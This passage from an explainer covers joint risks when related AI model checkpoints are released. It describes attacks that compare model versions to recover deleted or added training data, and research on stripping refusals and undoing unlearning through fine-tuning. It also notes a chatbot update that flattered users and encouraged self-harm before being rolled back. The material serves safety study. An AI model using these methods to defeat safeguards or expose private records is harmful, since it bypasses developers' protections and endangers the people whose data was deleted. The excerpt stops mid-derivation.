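# Joint Risks of Releasing Related AI Model Checkpoints

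## Checkpoints, model families and forms of access

In AI safety, joint risk is harm that becomes possible, or easier to cause, only when someone has two or more related checkpoints of an AI model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training or revision. Checkpoints are related when they share a training run, an ancestor or most of their training data. Developers often publish such sets, usually for good reasons. Researchers want to study how training unfolds, and users want a version that fits their hardware. The worry is that comparing versions can expose information that no single version would. If a developer deletes private records and then publishes a corrected model, the differences between the old and new versions may help someone identify those records.

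How serious this is depends on what the versions have in common and on how much of each an outsider can see.

### What a checkpoint contains

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation whose results depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between the network's processing units. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A checkpoint records the values of all the weights at one moment.

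The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might receive a probability of 0.9 while tens of thousands of other tokens share the remainder. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The finished text shows only the tokens drawn, but the probabilities contain much more information, and some providers reveal part of them.

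### One training run, many models

Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months for the largest models. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. To turn a base model into a chat model, developers typically fine-tune it on sample conversations and then reward outputs that people prefer.

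A single project produces a series of checkpoints, starting with snapshots from the middle of pretraining, followed by the base model and then the chat model. The developer may also train a version without certain data, and later release a series of updates with dates in their names. Many developers also train smaller or larger models on much the same text, such as the two sizes of gpt-oss that OpenAI released in August 2025. Models of different sizes are less closely related than a base model and its chat version, because their weights do not correspond one to one and so cannot be subtracted from each other.

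Deep Ignorance, a suite of models from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is an unusually well-documented family. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant of a dangerous subject if the relevant documents never enter its training data. They used dual-use biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a second phase called annealing, on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. They trained one version on all the data and the others on data filtered using a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter removed any document containing two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weaker filters passed such documents to a small classifier for a second check,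 and the weakest removed under 1%.

The suite has 18 models, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Models | What sets them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 4 | No filter, or one of three filter strengths |
| Pretraining and annealing | 6 | No filter, or one of five filter combinations |
| Annealed models with added safeguards | 6 | Later training to disrupt the processing of hazardous biology |
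| Models with false knowledge | 2 | Strong filter, plus synthetic documents containing deliberate errors about biology |

Most of these come with their own history. According to the model card for the unfiltered version, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the pretraining-stage models have 101 checkpoints each and the annealed ones 11. The six models with added safeguards have no intermediate checkpoints, since the researchers made them from finished models. That still adds up to more than 470 sets of weights, and more than 100,000 possible pairs. Most of those pairs are surely dull, like two neighbouring snapshots from one run. The pair of most obvious interest is an unfiltered model and its filtered twin. On a multiple-choice test of the biology in question, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scores about 43% and the version with the strong filter throughout about 35%.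 (The filtered models also resist later attempts to train the knowledge back in.)

The suite is valuable to researchers because little except the data varies. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the project, stresses that all other settings are identical, so a difference in behaviour can be traced to the filter. It recommends the models for model diffing, or comparing two checkpoints to find what training between them changed. The same similarity between models would also help anyone with worse motives. The family is incomplete, though, because all the models are the same size and there is no chat version. According to the model card, they do not follow instructions and often fall into repetition.

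### Fine-tuning as a small correction

Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight. The weight difference, calculated by subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's, is then as large as the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much more compact method called low-rank adaptation. It is now common enough that many published models differ from their parents only by a LoRA correction.

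A network stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Call one of the original matrices W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The fine-tuned matrix is then

W = W₀ + BA.

The saving comes from how thin B and A are. A square matrix in a Deep Ignorance model is 4,096 entries wide, so it has about 16.8 million entries. If the correction has rank eight, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the two together have 65,536 entries, or one for every 256 in the original. Training starts with B at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Hu and colleagues report that in GPT-3, with a width of 12,288, a rank of one or two could be enough. In one of their set-ups, the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and a hundred customised versions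 took up about 354 gigabytes instead of the 35 terabytes needed for full copies.

A developer can publish the correction by itself or add it to the original and publish the sum. Adding it does not hide it, because anyone who has two of the three pieces (original, correction and sum) can compute the third, apart from rounding error. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the correction BA from the sum recovers the original W₀, and they present this as a convenience for switching between tasks.

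### Removing data, and copying behaviour

Developers sometimes need to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, or the records of a person who has requested deletion. Unlearning means changing or retraining a model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer influences it, and there are two broad approaches.

Exact unlearning means retraining a model without the deleted data. *FIT to Forget* (2026) requires the new model to be statistically indistinguishable from one never trained on that data, which retraining from scratch guarantees. A variant that needs less compute splits the training data into portions and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one portion. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) notes that many researchers regard exact unlearning as the "gold standard" for safety, but full retraining takes a lot of compute. One full run for a Deep Ignorance model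 took about five days on 128 high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make the models competitive with the best of their size. Repeating a frontier training run for every deletion request is not feasible.

Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model with a relatively short round of extra training that removes the unwanted material or at least makes it inaccessible. This takes far less compute but offers much weaker guarantees. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have consistently undone the effects of such methods with dozens of steps of further fine-tuning.

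The two approaches also produce models that are related to the original in different ways. Exact unlearning by full retraining makes no use of the original model's weights, as *AMUN* (2025) observes, so the two models have mostly data in common. An approximately unlearned model is a direct descendant of the original, and the difference between their weights records the edit. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resemble the product of exact unlearning, except that a little of the remaining text was repeated to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. Its models with added safeguards resemble approximate unlearning, because their main technique, circuit breaking, trains LoRA corrections at several layers to scramble the network's internal processing of hazardous text while preserving the rest.

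Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer does not need access to the teacher's weights, so the student can inherit behaviour from another company's model that the developer used only through a paid interface.

### Three levels of access

Auditors usually speak of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Usage varies in the middle. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives the return of output probabilities as its example of grey-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also includes some of the network's internal activity and permission to fine-tune. For comparing checkpoints, the narrower division is the handier one:

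| Access | What the outsider receives | What the outsider can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Generated text | Answers to the same questions, with enough repeats to rule out chance |
| Output probabilities | Text, plus probabilities for some or all possible next tokens | Probabilities for the same input, token by token |
| Full weights | The whole model, and with it every output probability | All of the above without limits or monitoring, plus internal activity and, where the shapes match, the weights themselves |

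Access to a model's output probabilities reveals more than one might expect beyond what its text shows. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, while looking for a cheap way to detect unannounced changes to a provider's model. They made 290 altered variants of five open models, some with as little as a single step of fine-tuning, and tested how well different methods could tell each variant from its original. Their own method uses the probabilities for just one output token. It averages them over several requests before comparing models, because they vary slightly even when the requests are identical.

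The probability method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. A statistical comparison of generated text scored 0.670, and a 100-question algebra test scored 0.878. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents with the probability method, $146 with the text comparison and $332 with the algebra test. When the alteration was deleting weights, the text comparison detected it reliably only once half the weights were gone, while the probability method detected it when roughly one in a thousand were gone.

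The test can show that a model changed but not how, and every method struggled to detect LoRA fine-tuning, which moves the weights far less than full fine-tuning does. Of the 710 services that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, only 23% returned the token probabilities the test uses, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Still, undisclosed updates seem to be common. Over more than four months of hourly checks on 189 services, the researchers flagged 37 probable changes. Two providers replied to their questions but declined to give details. If a model changes while an outsider is logging its outputs, the outsider gets partial evidence about two checkpoints, even though the provider advertises only one.

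Someone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other to see exactly which weights changed and by how much, without using statistics. This works whether or not the developer used LoRA. Working out what the developer did from those changes is a separate and harder problem.

### Why an old version stays available

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released for download. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

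Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal does little to stop a determined person who saved the files or finds them elsewhere. Developers of open models also cannot make anyone install an update.

When a developer finds private data in a model with published weights, retrains without it and publishes the new weights, the flawed version remains in circulation and outsiders can compare it with the clean one. With a closed model, the developer can retire the old version, leaving outsiders with only the outputs they recorded. A staged release lets a developer widen access gradually, but the developer cannot take back weights already released, so every later checkpoint in the family has to be safe to publish alongside them.

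## What it means for a risk to belong to a pair

Suppose a company reports that its ten employees earn 50,000 a year on average. One of them leaves, nobody else's pay changes, and the next report gives an average of 48,000 for the remaining nine. An auditor who checked each report separately would have passed both, because nobody could work out one person's salary from either report alone. But anyone with both reports can calculate what the person who left earned. Ten times 50,000 is 500,000, nine times 48,000 is 432,000, and the difference is 68,000.

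Related checkpoints can leak information in the same way. But an attacker can often do a lot with one checkpoint, so any claim about the risk of a pair should count only what the attacker gains from having both.

### A definition with a baseline

Call the two checkpoints A and B, and fix a particular harm and a budget. The harm might be identifying someone whose records trained the model, or getting competent help with a dangerous task. Write V(A) for the most an attacker can achieve with A alone on that budget, measured for instance as a success rate, and V(A, B) for the most the attacker can achieve with both. The joint risk is

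J(A, B) = V(A, B) − max{V(A), V(B)}.

The subtracted term is the single-checkpoint baseline. It uses the larger of the two values because an attacker limited to one checkpoint would pick the more useful one. In the salary example, an attacker with one checkpoint could only make a vague guess of around 50,000, so nearly all of the disclosure is joint.

J is never negative, since an attacker with two checkpoints can always ignore one. In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. They also measured the gain by training a separate model for each of several tasks on the same set of face photographs, then pooling the models' outputs. The pooled attack was right 86.9% of the time, which they put at 18.4% above the best attack on any single model.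 The gains were smaller for medical images (7.8%) and blog posts (9.8%). They note that other researchers have found membership inference to be little better than guessing on very large generative models, so these figures may not apply to a frontier chatbot.

Joint risk depends on the attacker's budget because a second checkpoint may make an attack cheaper without making anything new possible. If identifying a deleted record costs $10,000 with one checkpoint and $100 with two, an attacker with $1,000 needs both checkpoints, so the joint risk is the whole harm. For an attacker with $20,000, the joint risk is zero because they can already afford the attack with one checkpoint.

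Attackers also have everyone else's models. Let P stand for everything already public apart from A and B. Putting P into every term gives

J(A, B | P) = V(P, A, B) − max{V(P, A), V(P, B)}.

If some unrelated open model already helps with the dangerous task as well as the pair does, this comes to zero, however large J looked in isolation. A developer who has published A and is now considering B would instead ask how far V(P, A, B) exceeds V(P, A). That difference includes whatever B would have added without A, so it can be large even when the joint risk is zero. OpenAI took a similar approach before releasing gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether malicious fine-tuning could bring the larger model up to the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical or cyber risk, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological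 capabilities already available in open models.

In practice nobody knows V, because nobody knows the best possible attack, so researchers can only report the best one they have tried. If they put too little effort into attacking the single checkpoint, they overestimate the joint risk, which is an easy mistake to make when the two-checkpoint result is the more exciting one. They can also overestimate it by allowing more attempts against several checkpoints than against one. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) measured how much memorised training text an attacker can extract from models. Pooling the text from several sizes of a model gave more than any one size did, and pooling checkpoints from a single training run raised the extraction rate by more than 1.5 times. Researchers could count all of these gains as joint risk only if they gave the attacker with one checkpoint as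 many attempts as the attacker with several.

### Three risks that look similar

Joint risk is most easily confused with the risk from a family's most dangerous member. A rough test is to imagine withholding one checkpoint at a time, since withholding either checkpoint removes a joint risk, while a risk that comes from one checkpoint goes away only if that checkpoint is withheld. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as harmful as possible before release, using only gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two sizes. That is a sensible way to estimate the risk from the most dangerous member, but it cannot show whether someone with both sizes could do more. The smaller model probably adds no help with biology, but it might add memorised text, because earlier work cited in *Towards More Realistic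 Extraction Attacks* found that larger models fail to memorise up to 10% of what smaller ones do.

Combining unrelated models poses a different problem. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tried to get models to write programs that did a set job but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a strong commercial model, nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, usually complied but wrote poor code. Neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, as graded by GPT-4, but together they succeeded 43% of the time, with the strong model doing the difficult, harmless part of the work and the weak one doing the easy, harmful part. To check that the gain came from combining models and not from dividing up the work, the researchers also tested each model alone, both on the whole task and on the same task broken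 into steps. With another open model, Mistral 7B, the combination reached about 50%, but Mistral alone reached 24%, so the danger was greater but the gain from combining was smaller.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in hazardous chemistry. Training an open model on a safeguarded frontier model's answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

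This kind of misuse works with any capable model and any compliant one, even if they are unrelated, so a developer cannot prevent it by being careful about its own model family. Jones and colleagues note that if the attacker has only copies of one model, their threat model reduces to ordinary single-model misuse. Related checkpoints are often close to being copies, which makes them poorly suited to dividing up a task but well suited to subtraction. The salary trick works because nine of the ten salaries are the same in both reports.

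The mathematics in Huang and colleagues covers only the first half of that contrast. For two models that are equally informative about a record, their formula for the amplification from pooling reduces to 2/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between what the two models leak. Independent models give a factor of 2, and identical models give a factor of 1, which means no gain. The formula assumes that both models trained on the same data, so it does not describe a pair where only one model trained on the record. For such a pair, a close resemblance between the models should help the attacker.

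Risk can also build up over successive releases. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models could push capabilities to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements". A developer who compares each release only with the one before might approve every step. But the last model would then be dangerous by itself, and an attacker would not need the others. Joint risk, by contrast, can exist even when the later checkpoint is no more capable than the earlier one.

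### Three families to try it on

Whether a base model and its chat version pose a joint risk depends on how easily an attacker can remove the chat model's refusals. The chat model is easier to use, but it refuses harmful requests, which the base model was never trained to do, so an attacker might gain from having both. If the attacker can easily strip the refusals from the chat model, V(chat) is already about as high as V(base, chat), and J is close to zero. If chat models one day have refusals that survive tampering, the same base model could become much more useful in combination with a chat model. Joint risk can therefore change over time without any change to either checkpoint.

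Whether an unlearned model adds risk when released alongside the original depends on the harm. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tested eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from a chat model with eight billion weights. The original answered 70% of the questions correctly on a four-option biology test, while the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, roughly what guessing gives. Anyone who wants the biology knowledge will use the original, and the unlearned model adds nothing to it. The risk is different if the developer was removing someone's medical records. The original may show traces of many people's records without any sign of whose were deleted, and the unlearned model may show no trace of the deleted ones. Comparing the two can help narrow down whose records were removed, much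 as with the salaries. The joint risk is zero for the first harm and possibly large for the second, so it makes little sense to call a pair of checkpoints safe or unsafe without naming the harm.

The third family consists of several descendants of a parent that the developer never released. The attacker wants the parent's weights, perhaps because the parent never had safety training. Several descendants together may be enough to determine those weights even if any one alone leaves too many possibilities. The formula extends to any number of checkpoints by subtracting what the best single checkpoint allows from what all of them allow together.

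Some developers may soon create families like this on purpose. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The developer would steer hazardous knowledge into particular experts during training, remove those experts before publishing the model, and keep the full version for authorised users. This creates a closely related pair with one member withheld, and its safety depends on outsiders being unable to rebuild the missing experts. An authorised user could also hold the public weights, but they would add little to the ability to misuse the hazardous knowledge that this user already has through the full model.

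### The case that a second checkpoint adds little

There is a serious objection to worrying about pairs at all. It has three premises:

1. Anyone who holds the weights of one open model can remove its safeguards cheaply.
2. The model keeps its abilities afterwards.
3. What the attacker wants is something that the model can already do.

If all three hold, the single-checkpoint baseline is already close to the ceiling, and a second checkpoint has almost nothing to add.

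For refusals, the evidence for the first two premises is strong. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to near 0% while its scores on general benchmarks held up. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) cut refusals in a model with 320 billion weights by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven benchmarks, though some categories of refusal partly survived. They detected no loss of capability.

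Approximate unlearning is not much harder to undo. Che and colleagues tested 65 unlearned models against 11 kinds of attack. For every method that left the model usable, fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on 128 examples or fewer recovered more than 30 percentage points on the biology test. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points. One method resisted most of the fine-tuning attacks, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently. All of these models descend from the same original, so other models may behave differently. Still, these results strongly suggest that an attacker does not need a second checkpoint to get past a refusal or light unlearning.

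Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. This is a rough estimate, not a measurement, but it matters here because it concerns the most resistant models available, which are the ones a defender of the joint-risk idea would want to cite.

Wallace and colleagues' most interesting results concern the third premise. After removing the model's refusals, they tried to raise its abilities, simulating an expert attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time. In biology, the model's scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. It still beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold, on only one of four internal biology tests, and by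 a single point. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Removing safeguards therefore gives an attacker the abilities the model already has, but even an expensive effort to add more may achieve little. The researchers suspected that further pretraining could help, for example on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so the model may have lacked the necessary data.

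### When the thing wanted is not in the checkpoint

The objection is weaker whenever its third premise fails. Removing refusals from a model does not reveal whose records its developer deleted or reproduce the exact weights of an unreleased parent. In both cases the attacker wants information that one checkpoint may not contain, and a baseline built on refusal tests is irrelevant to either harm.

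Knowledge that a model never learned is a harder case, because an attacker can try to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the filtered Deep Ignorance models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, drawn from the same collection as the exam questions. The scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. By contrast, a little fine-tuning on biology undid circuit breaking, the safeguard added to finished models. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid it, but left the filtered models' ignorance intact.

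O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens are "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and in their plain-language account they claim only resistance, not robustness. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which is little obstacle to an attacker. The researchers hope a shortage of data will hold attackers back. Building the collection of biology papers and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The filtered models could also use hazardous information placed in the prompt, and no defence the researchers tested survived fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. Filtering seems to hold back precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but it does not reliably prevent general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful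 requests.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the headline result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They changed the stored weights of the Deep Ignorance checkpoints in a way that took little compute and left the models' behaviour the same. After a short run of fine-tuning, the altered filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 58.5% without the change and 68.9% for the ordinary unfiltered model. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once this effect is accounted for. That seems too strong, since on questions held back from training the altered filtered model reached 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, with a spread of several points between runs. The experiment was also far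 shorter than 10,000 steps. But it suggests that the single-checkpoint baseline in the original tests was too low.

Safeguards for single models are improving, at least for small models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of those documents. In a model with about one billion weights, filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens of medical fine-tuning, while the combined method failed after 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. This advantage grew with model size, from only threefold in their smallest model. Unlearning after pretraining barely improved on filtering.

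Glarou and Jaggi's figure for filtering alone looks alarmingly low next to the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, but the two tests used different endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one did, whereas O'Brien and colleagues looked at answers to exam questions. The models also differ in size and subject. Nobody can yet quote a single figure for how much protection filtering gives, though even two million tokens is not much text.

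If such methods keep improving, V(A) will fall for a well-protected checkpoint, and help from a relative will matter more to an attacker. But publishing a filtered model next to its unfiltered twin creates no joint risk for the missing knowledge, because an attacker can use the twin and skip the fine-tuning. A family would be more worrying if no member were enough alone, such as a highly capable filtered model published beside an older, weaker relative that still has the knowledge. The resistance tests described here do not measure whether anyone could combine the two with less effort than it would take to teach the capable model the missing knowledge from scratch.

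O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered twin and the rest of the suite, reasoning that all their models are weaker than other open models already available. As a precaution, they withheld the documents they had filtered out.

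## Recovering training data from two versions of a model

A second checkpoint is most useful to an attacker who wants to know how the training data changed. Successive versions of a model usually share nearly all their data, so most of what they learned cancels out when the attacker compares them. The cancellation is imperfect because training involves random choices, and two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. The attacker has to distinguish the effect of a few changed documents from these random differences. Researchers have done this for text added in an update and for text deleted on request, mostly in models far smaller than today's chatbots.

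### Text added in an update

A predictive keyboard needs regular retraining to keep up with new words, and its developer may use customers' messages as training data. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) studied what an attacker could learn about the text used in such an update by comparing the model before and after it. The attacker needs only the output probabilities of both versions, not their weights.

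They rate a phrase by how much more likely the update made it. For each token, take the probability that the updated model M′ gives it after the preceding tokens, subtract the probability that the old model M gives it, and add up the results:

DS(t₁ … tₙ) = Σᵢ [M′(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)]

The differential score adds up the change in each token's probability between the two versions of the model. A five-token phrase could reach the maximum of 5 only if the update raised every token's probability from 0 to 1. A relative version of the score divides each change by the old probability, so a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 99 to the relative score but only 0.0099 to the plain one. The researchers found that the relative version is more robust to random differences between training runs.

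A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ possible five-token sequences, too many to score. The attack therefore builds phrases one token at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring candidates at each step, so it can miss a phrase whose first few tokens score low.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it from scratch on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. They describe the addition as 25,000 tokens from 940 messages, though a later section of the paper gives the newsgroup's size as about 430,000 tokens. Given only the word "Turkey", a search using both models returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase appears six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. When the search used the updated model alone, the phrase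 was not in the top 10,000 results, and it reached the top 100 only with the longer prompt "Turkey searched an". The updated model is the right single-checkpoint baseline here because the old model had never seen the phrase, so access to both checkpoints clearly made the phrase much easier to recover.

The attacker had to guess the first word, because the search missed the phrase without it. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", which appears twice, ranked near the top only after the attacker supplied five of its six words.

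An attacker with no hint about the new data can still learn its topic. When the researchers added messages from an ice hockey newsgroup, a search with no starting word produced "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff". In the Middle East test, however, the high-scoring phrase "Partition of northern Israel" appears nowhere in the messages. An attacker who sees only the list of results cannot tell which phrases are quotations.

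Researchers found that adding a lot of harmless public text to an update did not hide a planted five-token phrase. The phrase's score stayed between 3.03 and 3.04 whether the update contained no extra public text or as much as the whole original dataset. The score was higher, between 3.25 and 3.56, when they continued training the old model on the new data instead of starting again. Continued training is now the more common situation. If a company fine-tunes a public model on its own email, anyone who can query the result can compare it with the public model, which serves as the old version.

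### What a weight difference reveals about the data

An attacker who has the weights of both versions can see the direction in which training moved them. For any document, the attacker can also calculate the gradient, which is the direction the weights would have to move for the model to predict that document better. Training consists of many small steps along such gradients, so a document that resembles the training data should have a gradient that points roughly the way the developer's training moved the weights.

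Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched public text for a substitute for a hidden fine-tuning dataset, using the difference between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Their method picks documents one by one so that the sum of their gradients points along this difference. It uses the sum because the documents that match best individually tend to be near-copies of each other.

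One test of the method used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to sort news stories into four categories. The method chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the fine-tuned model supplied the category labels. A new model trained on those passages classified 80% of news stories correctly, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. On film reviews, the gain over random selection was smaller, from 55% to 64%, compared with 81% for the real data.

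These figures show that the weight difference contains information about the dataset, but the accuracy itself does not harm anyone, since an attacker who holds the fine-tuned model can already classify news with it. The results are less alarming if the attacker wants the hidden text, because the method found useful substitutes that were hardly closer to the original than random passages. On a measure of distance in meaning, the chosen passages scored 1.07, random ones 1.11, and genuine training examples about 0.69. Morris and colleagues suggest that the method may locate the actual training data if that data has leaked into the public pool. Its selections did improve as the leaked share of the pool rose, but random selections would also contain more of the real data as that share rose.

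A developer may also want to keep secret the proportions in which it mixed different kinds of training data. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison try to recover those proportions from a base model and its fine-tuned version. They blend the two sets of weights at 15 points between them, as a stand-in for the unpublished training history. At each point they measure how strongly sample documents of each kind pull the blended model towards the fine-tuned one. A small neural network, trained on mixtures the researchers made themselves, converts these measurements into estimated proportions.

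The estimates missed the true share of each category by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both old and small language models. Guessing equal shares would miss by 15.4 points. A cruder method, which counts the individual documents that show signs of membership in the training data, missed by 6.3 and 14.1 points, so the new method cut the error by about a quarter. But the cruder method also compares the two checkpoints, so the experiment has no single-checkpoint baseline. The attacker also needs to know the categories in advance and have samples of each. The categories tested were only classes within one dataset, such as the star ratings of restaurant reviews, whereas a modern chatbot's training data comes from dozens of sources.

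The blended models worked better than real snapshots from the training run, which gave errors of 7.4 and 12.1 points. Huang, Goyal and colleagues attribute this to noise in real training. Publishing the intermediate checkpoints would not have helped this attack.

### How deleting a record can expose it

If a clinic trains a model on patients with some disease, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. A patient might ask for their record to be deleted to prevent this. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether deletion can instead reveal that the record was in the data.

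The attack targets classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and report a probability for each. The attacker has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained on it and later removed it. The attacker first trains practice models on similar data, deletes known records, and retrains. The attacker then compares how the probabilities shift for deleted records and for records that were never in the data, and trains a simple attack model to distinguish the two patterns. Finally, the attacker queries both versions of the real model with the record of interest and feeds the outputs to the attack model, which predicts whether the record was deleted.

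The researchers compared this with ordinary membership inference on the original model, which is the right baseline. They report the AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random deleted record above a random record that was never in the data, so 0.5 is a coin flip. In each test, the developer had removed one record and retrained from scratch:

| Target model and data | Original only | Both versions |
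|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census incomes | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, Instagram check-ins | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| ResNet50, small photographs | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Simple image network, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

In the first two rows, the baseline attack detected nothing from the original models, but publishing a corrected model exposed the person it was meant to protect. The last row shows that this does not always happen. Chen and colleagues suggest that decision trees do badly because removing one record can visibly change the structure of the tree, which has no close counterpart in a language model. Their models also had only about 5,000 training records each, so each record had much more influence than it would in a web-scale dataset. Deleting ten records together reduced the AUC for logistic regression from 0.972 to 0.842, because each deletion partly masked the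 others.

Du, Wang and Ren (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, ran a similar test on language models with 1.3 to 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned to classify reviews. The developer used approximate unlearning, running training in reverse on the deleted reviews to make the model worse at them. With the original model alone, two standard attacks scored between 0.42 and 0.51. Comparing each review's error before and after unlearning raised the scores to between 0.64 and 0.72. The unlearning method works by raising the error on the deleted reviews, which makes this result less surprising.

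They then tried to rebuild a deleted review from the weight difference, without knowing any of its words. The method starts from random text and adjusts it until its gradient matches the difference. For one review, "hide new secretions from the parental units", the attack on the largest model recovered "hide secretions from parental units" surrounded by gibberish, which is enough to tell a reader most of what the review said. Across six combinations of model and dataset, between 27% and 66% of the words or word-pieces in the reconstructions were correct. The abstract's claim of more than 60% holds for only one of the six. In these tests, they removed a single review with two steps of reversed training, which is about the easiest case for an attacker because the weight difference then contains little else.

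### Extracting text after exact unlearning

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that fully retraining a model without the deleted text can help an attacker recover that text word for word, even though full retraining leaves no reversed training steps to decode.

The attacker in the study can get output probabilities from both models, either by downloading the weights or through an interface. The attacker also knows the beginning of each deleted text, by default the first half, and tries to produce the rest. This is a lot to know, but it could be realistic for structured records, where someone may know a patient's name, birth date and date of visit and want the diagnosis.

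The attack starts from an assumption about how the two models relate. Suppose that training the post-deletion model on the deleted text would turn it back into something like the original. The original's probabilities would then be a blend of the post-deletion model's probabilities and those of an imaginary model that had learned only the deleted text. Write p_orig for the original, p_del for the post-deletion model and q for the imaginary one. If λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the deleted text in the blend, then

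p_orig ∝ p_del^(1−λ) × q^λ.

The attacker knows both versions of p and wants q. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

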